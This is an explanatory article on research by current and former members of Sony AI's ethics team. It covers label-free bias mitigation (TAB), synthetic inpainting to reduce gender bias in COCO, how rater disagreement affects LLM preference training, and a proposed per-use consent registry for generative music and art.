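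Researchers usually measure success by worst-group accuracy. They split the test images into groups, such as waterbirds over water and waterbirds over land, and report the accuracy for the group on which the model does worst. Many methods for improving worst-group accuracy don't need group labels during training, but developers must still choose the methods' settings. They normally pick the ones that give the best overall accuracy on a separate validation set. If that set contains the same bias as the training data, a model that relies on the background will score well, and developers may reject a fairer one.

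Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, call the cost of this mistake the price of unawareness:

price = best worst-group accuracy with any settings ÷ worst-group accuracy with the settings chosen

A price of 1 means the developer lost nothing. Their own four-step method, Targeted Augmentations for Bias mitigation (TAB), has no extra settings to choose, so its price is always 1.

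1. Train an ordinary model and record its loss, a measure of its error, on every training image after each pass through the data.
2. Within each class, use a standard clustering method to split the images into two clusters with similar loss histories. Images that fit the shortcut tend to become easy early, while exceptions stay hard for longer, so the smaller cluster should contain many exceptions.
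3. Add randomly chosen copies from the smaller cluster until the two are the same size. If a class has 900 images in one cluster and 100 in the other, this means adding 800 copies.
4. Train a new model from scratch on the enlarged dataset.

The researchers tested TAB on colored handwritten digits and on three sets of photographs: Waterbirds, CelebA (where the task is to recognize blond hair, which is correlated with gender) and BAR, a set of human actions. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The last column shows results for a method that used group labels in training.

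| Task | Ordinary training | TAB | Training with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digit | 56.0 | 81.9 | 57.7 |
| Which digit | 47.0 | 63.3 | 59.3 |
| Waterbirds | 44.9 | 55.9 | 68.5 |
| CelebA | 34.8 | 40.0 | 85.7 |
| BAR (worst class) | 29.6 | 38.9 | not available |

TAB beat ordinary training on every task, and overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on Waterbirds and CelebA. A TAB run took up to 2.5 times as long as ordinary training. However, Just Train Twice, a rival method, took 14.8 times as long as TAB on one of the digit tasks when the researchers included the time spent searching for good settings.

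The CelebA result is much less impressive. TAB gained about five points, while using group labels gained about 50. The exceptions made up less than 1% of the training images, and the clustering picked out only 41% of them. The price of unawareness also implies that, with the best settings, Just Train Twice would have reached roughly 60% on Waterbirds and another rival, Learning from Failure, about 67% on CelebA, both higher than TAB's results. TAB is a sensible choice for a developer who has no group information, but even a small labeled validation set might make an older method better.

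### Putting different people in the same scene

Yusuke Hirota of Osaka University worked on changing the training pictures themselves. The paper has seven authors and four institutions, but only Yuta Nakashima, also of Osaka, has no stated Sony connection. Andrews, Apostolos Modas and Xiang were at Sony, and according to a footnote, Hirota, Zhao and Papakyriakopoulos did their work during their time there. Hirota isn't called an intern there, as Espinosa Zarlenga is in a similar note.

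The project continued Zhao's research on combinations of objects. Developers can balance a dataset so that labeled objects, such as skateboards, appear equally often with men and women, but they can't do this for unlabeled features, such as the colors in the background. Formally, the aim is p(a | g) = p(a), meaning that the chance of seeing any feature a should be the same for every group g.

In *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024) build a dataset that shows every group in every scene, so that the scene gives no clue to a person's gender. They mask the person in a photograph and use an inpainting model, an image generator that fills in missing areas, to replace them with a synthetic person. A text prompt specifies a woman or a man, and the rest of the scene stays the same.

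The generator may have stereotypes of its own, such as putting women in brighter clothes. One of the dataset makers in the interview study had made a similar objection, that synthetic data still has the same underlying distribution. The researchers therefore make 30 versions for each group and rank them in three ways:

- how well the picture matches the prompt, according to CLIP, a model that compares images with text;
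- whether an object detector finds the same objects as in the original;
- how close the colors are to the original after both pictures have been shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels.

They add up the three ranks and keep the version with the lowest total. A picture ranked first, sixth and fifth has a total of 12, so it loses to one ranked third, second and fourth, with a total of 9.

The main test used 28,487 training images from COCO. To see whether a model guessed gender from the scene, the researchers hid the people in the test images and compared how often it predicted each gender. An unbiased model would have a ratio of 1. They also measured leakage, which is how much more a model's list of objects reveals about gender than the correct list does, with 0 as the ideal. For ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the results were:

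| Training data or method | Accuracy score | Gender ratio | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 66.4 | 6.3 | 13.4 |
| Fewer images, balanced by object | 58.3 | 2.0 | 12.2 |
| Adversarial training | 63.3 | not applicable | 3.3 |
| Original and synthetic | 66.9 | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| Synthetic only | 66.0 | 1.1 | 7.5 |

Using only synthetic people brought the ratio close to 1 with almost no loss of accuracy. Adversarial training, which removes gender information inside the model, reduced leakage further but made the classifier less accurate. Adding synthetic pictures to the originals worked less well than replacing them, so a developer can't assume that adding balanced data will cancel out the original bias.

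The method also helped with captions, lowering the gender ratio for the captioning model ClipCap from 2.5 to 1.3. Hirota's earlier method, LIBRA, which edits captions after a model has written them, had raised it to 6.5. But on another model, BLIP-2, LIBRA did better on a separate measure of gender bias.

Hirota and colleagues present inpainting as a way to avoid altering real people's appearance without their consent. But the scenes still come from COCO, and the method replaces only the largest one or two people in each picture, so other real people can remain. The filters also check objects and colors but not pose or facial expression, which the generator's stereotypes could still affect.

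## What former and current members have done since

Dora Zhao and Orestis Papakyriakopoulos had moved from Sony to universities by the time the inpainting paper they helped write appeared in 2024. They have since worked together on how people's ratings shape chatbots. William Thong has gone to Apple. Alice Xiang still leads the Sony lab, whose research has shifted from photographs of people to the rights of artists.

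### Papakyriakopoulos in Munich

Papakyriakopoulos has been professor of societal computing at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) since 2024, according to TUM's *Prof. Dr. Orestis Papakyriakopoulos*. He also heads the Civic Machines Lab, which holds workshops for researchers, companies, nonprofits and policymakers. He had earned his doctorate in computer science at TUM, after studying civil engineering in Athens and the philosophy of science and technology in Munich.

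In TUM's interview *The way to fair digital technologies*, he said he wants to document problems such as discrimination and hate speech, show policymakers how to regulate the technology, and study how to collect data more inclusively and build models that are fair from the first stages of design. The third aim continues the Sony team's work on data collection, but he now wants to do it "independently of the big tech companies". The speed of change makes this difficult, and a student had just told him that a model they had developed six months earlier was already too old for their experiments.

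Papakyriakopoulos was one of three general chairs of the 2025 FAccT conference, where researchers discuss fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. *Attitudes Toward Facial Analysis AI*, a study from the 2024 conference by Chiara Ullstein of TUM, Papakyriakopoulos and nine others, compares what people in Argentina, Kenya, Japan and the United States think of software that analyzes faces. At Sony, he and his colleagues had studied how to build and test software that analyzes pictures of people.

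In his work with Zhao, he returns to another problem from the Sony years: what to do when annotators disagree. Developers of large language models often ask people to rate responses, then train the model to produce more of what the raters liked. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how much it matters who the raters are and how developers combine their ratings. Dalia Ali is at TUM, and the third author, Allison Koenecke of Cornell, had co-led the speech datasheet project.

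They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. The prompts all concerned gender, and the responses came from a model without safety filtering so that people would see some bad ones. Raters gave differing scores in 85.3% of cases. They also found about a fifth of the responses they considered emotionally aware to be toxic.

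Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. (These figures come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe odds rather than distances on the rating scale.)

The researchers then trained seven language models further on different versions of the ratings. They mostly used direct preference optimization, which makes the better of two responses more likely and the worse one less likely. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results. The table shows how toxicity changed under five ways of handling disagreement, compared with no extra training.

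| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters contains useful information, which majority voting suppresses. But averaging also removes disagreement, and it did almost as well as keeping every rating, so the result is better evidence for counting everyone's score than for keeping the scores separate. Full agreement was rare, so the version limited to those examples gave the models far less to learn from, which may explain much of its poor result.

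The choice of raters mattered less. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. This may be because conservative and Black participants had rated the original responses more generously, which left less to correct.

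GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, but relying on a single automated judge is awkward in a study whose premise is that people disagree about what is toxic. Ali and colleagues also acknowledge that their sample had too few conservatives, older adults and gender minorities.

### Zhao at Stanford

In January 2026, Zhao described herself as a third-year doctoral student in computer science at Stanford, advised by Michael Bernstein and Diyi Yang, so she probably started in autumn 2023. She had just begun a part-time internship at Microsoft on helping workers learn new skills. The Brown Institute for Media Innovation, which supports her research, says her main interest is letting communities take part in designing and evaluating AI systems (Brown Institute's *Dora Zhao*).

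Zhao has moved away from image datasets and now wants to measure the harms of new AI systems and build systems that serve users' long-term interests instead of short-term engagement. Her dblp bibliography, *Dora Zhao*, includes a 2025 paper on how relationships with chatbots affect people's well-being, with Yutong Zhang as first author, and another on aligning social media ranking algorithms with values, led by Farnaz Jahanbakhsh. A third paper is about measuring the values that social media posts express, which, like measuring dataset diversity, requires defining an abstract concept in measurable terms.

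Other papers are closer to the Sony work. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), which Zhao wrote with Yiwei Yang and others, examines whether models that handle both images and text can generalize beyond the spurious correlations they have seen. *SPHERE* (2025), on which Zhao and Qianou Ma are joint first authors, proposes an "evaluation card" for systems that people and AI use together, similar to a datasheet for a dataset. Zhao puts *Knoll* (2025) first in *research*, her own selection of papers. She wrote it with Bernstein and Yang for a conference on user interfaces, and it is about a shared "knowledge ecosystem" for large language models.

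### Thong, Joniak and four colleagues

Thong is now a machine learning engineer at Apple in Zurich and works on data curation, model evaluation and generative models for images, according to Thong's website. Data curation and evaluation were also central to the team's research at Sony. The website gives no date for the move. The latest paper listed there, on FHIBE, came out in late 2025 after three years of work, so its publication date doesn't show when Thong moved.

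Przemyslaw Joniak's publications are harder to follow after the internship. Joniak's entry in ML Anthology, a bibliography of machine-learning research, lists three papers, all written with Xiang. The last two are from 2023, and the entry gives no employer.

The positions of Julienne LaChance, Apostolos Modas, Aida Rahmattalabi and Swami Sankaranarayanan are uncertain. Xiang's publication list at Sony AI doesn't mark any of them as external, but it doesn't mark Thong either. Apart from FHIBE, the latest papers on the list by Modas and Sankaranarayanan are from 2024, LaChance's is from 2023, and Rahmattalabi's is from 2022.

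### Who was still at Sony in 2026

A preprint dated April 13, 2026 lists Xiang, Wiebke Hutiri, Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, Shruti Nagpal and Austin Hoag as affiliated with Sony AI. Sony AI still listed Hutiri as a research scientist on its site in mid-November, and Scheuerman as a member of the AI Ethics team at the end of that month.

Scheuerman has continued to study the people who make datasets. *How Data Workers Shape Datasets* (2025), with Allison Woodruff and Jed Brubaker, is about workers companies hire to collect pictures and label them with identity categories. Clients often expect them to work quickly and objectively, like machines, but the workers' backgrounds influence what they see. Another of Scheuerman's 2025 papers examines large language models from the perspective of trans people.

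He also led *Responsibly Training Foundation Models* (Scheuerman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a workshop on how to assemble the enormous datasets used to train foundation models, a problem the team's earlier guidelines had left open. The organizers planned to turn the discussions into a framework of challenges and possible solutions.

The evidence for Jerone Andrews dates from December 2025, when Sony AI still listed Andrews as a research scientist on the same two flagships. Andrews, Xiang and Yunhao Ba wrote *GenDataAgent*, on training models with synthetic data, with three others. Earlier methods sampled synthetic examples uniformly. GenDataAgent generates them in rounds while the model is being fine-tuned, and is designed to match the kind of data the model is meant to handle. Like the inpainting project, it selects synthetic data carefully, but to improve training in general rather than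 to reduce gender bias.

Sony lists *GenDataAgent* as a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), but dblp lists it in the proceedings of the 2025 conference. The proceedings are more reliable, so the paper is not evidence of what Andrews was doing in 2026.

### From fairness in pictures to the rights of creators

FHIBE brought Xiang wider recognition. In December 2025, *Nature* named her one of its "Ones to Watch" for 2026 (Sony AI, 2025). Her Sony profile now lists this as a place among "Nature's Top 10 Scientists to Watch", but the "Ones to Watch" are separate from the ten people in *Nature's 10*, who were at the heart of 2025's big science stories (Nature Asia, 2025).

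*Nature* praised Xiang for showing that developers can train AI models on ethically sourced images, though FHIBE is a dataset for testing models, not training them.

By then the lab's focus was changing. In January 2025, Sony AI (2025) had described the flagship broadly, as a response to some of AI's most complex challenges. Xiang's current profile describes a lab working on responsible AI for creative industries and on protecting creators' rights, and AI Magazine's *The AI Interview* (2026) describes her team in almost the same words.

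Sony's business probably explains much of the change. The group owns music, film and game companies, which have an interest both in using generative AI and in stopping others from using it to copy their work. Other teams at Sony AI were already working on this. Sony AI's year-end review (2025) describes research on tracing which recordings most influenced a piece of AI-generated music, and on whether hidden watermarks in audio survive compression. The ethics team had also finished FHIBE, so it was free to start something else.

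Sony still listed the team's older concerns, bias and privacy, in an advertisement for a summer 2026 internship, alongside copyright, guardrails and the evaluation of generative models. The internship's title, *Research Intern-AI Ethics*, also kept the team's old name. Xiang still makes much the same argument about data. She told AI Magazine that people scrutinize an AI system's output because that is the part they see, but that the problems begin earlier, in the data.

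### Consent at the moment of use

The April 2026 preprint, *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, extends the team's work on consent to music and art. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) object that AI developers treat anything online as available unless its owner opts out. Website owners usually opt out with robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated crawlers should leave alone. Crawlers can ignore the file, and artists can't add it to every site that hosts a copy of their work. Opting out also comes too late for any model already trained on a song.

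Agreeing to training is not much better, because it means accepting every future use of the model at once. Copyright doesn't usually cover an artist's style either, although many users ask for pictures or songs in the style of someone famous.

Hutiri and colleagues would keep consent to training but add a second check each time someone uses the finished model. It would work as follows:

1. A user asks for a song or picture, and a software agent picks out any artists or works named in the request.
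2. A second agent looks them up in a consent registry, a database where rights holders set their conditions.
3. If the request meets all the conditions, the model generates the result and the system credits the rights holders, who can then be paid. If it doesn't, the first agent suggests a change.

Anything missing from the registry is off limits. Rights holders can set an end date for their consent, change its terms or withdraw it. They can also treat different parts of a request differently. If someone asks to turn their own photo into a Studio Ghibli-style picture for Instagram, the photo needs no further permission, but the studio could forbid the use of its style or allow it only on certain platforms.

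The paper's main example is a request for the song "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the musician Grimes. Hutiri and colleagues take Grimes's conditions from a real pilot project. In their example, these conditions allow people to use the voice with their own original material but not with someone else's song. The system therefore rejects the request, and would have done so anyway because the song is not in the example registry.

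This addresses a weakness in FHIBE's form of consent, which is that withdrawing pictures can't undo software already built with them. A check at the moment of use could still stop software from generating the next song or picture. An end date would also help people like the voice actors in Hutiri's earlier paper, whose contracts predated current voice cloning.

The proposal is a design with a worked example, and Hutiri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how accurately such a system could check requests. It also depends on users naming the artist. If someone instead describes a singer's voice closely, a model trained on that singer's recordings might still imitate it. Hutiri and colleagues suggest steering vague requests toward particular artists who have given consent, but do not specify how.

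The registry would also face practical problems. The songwriter, performer and record label may want different conditions for the same song, and someone would have to run the registry across countries with different laws. Famous artists would probably earn the most, because users are more likely to ask for them by name. Sony owns a large music catalog, so it would also have a stake in any such system. Many artists oppose any use of AI in creative work. Hutiri and colleagues concede that, for these artists, finer control over consent is no substitute for regulation and stronger labor protections.
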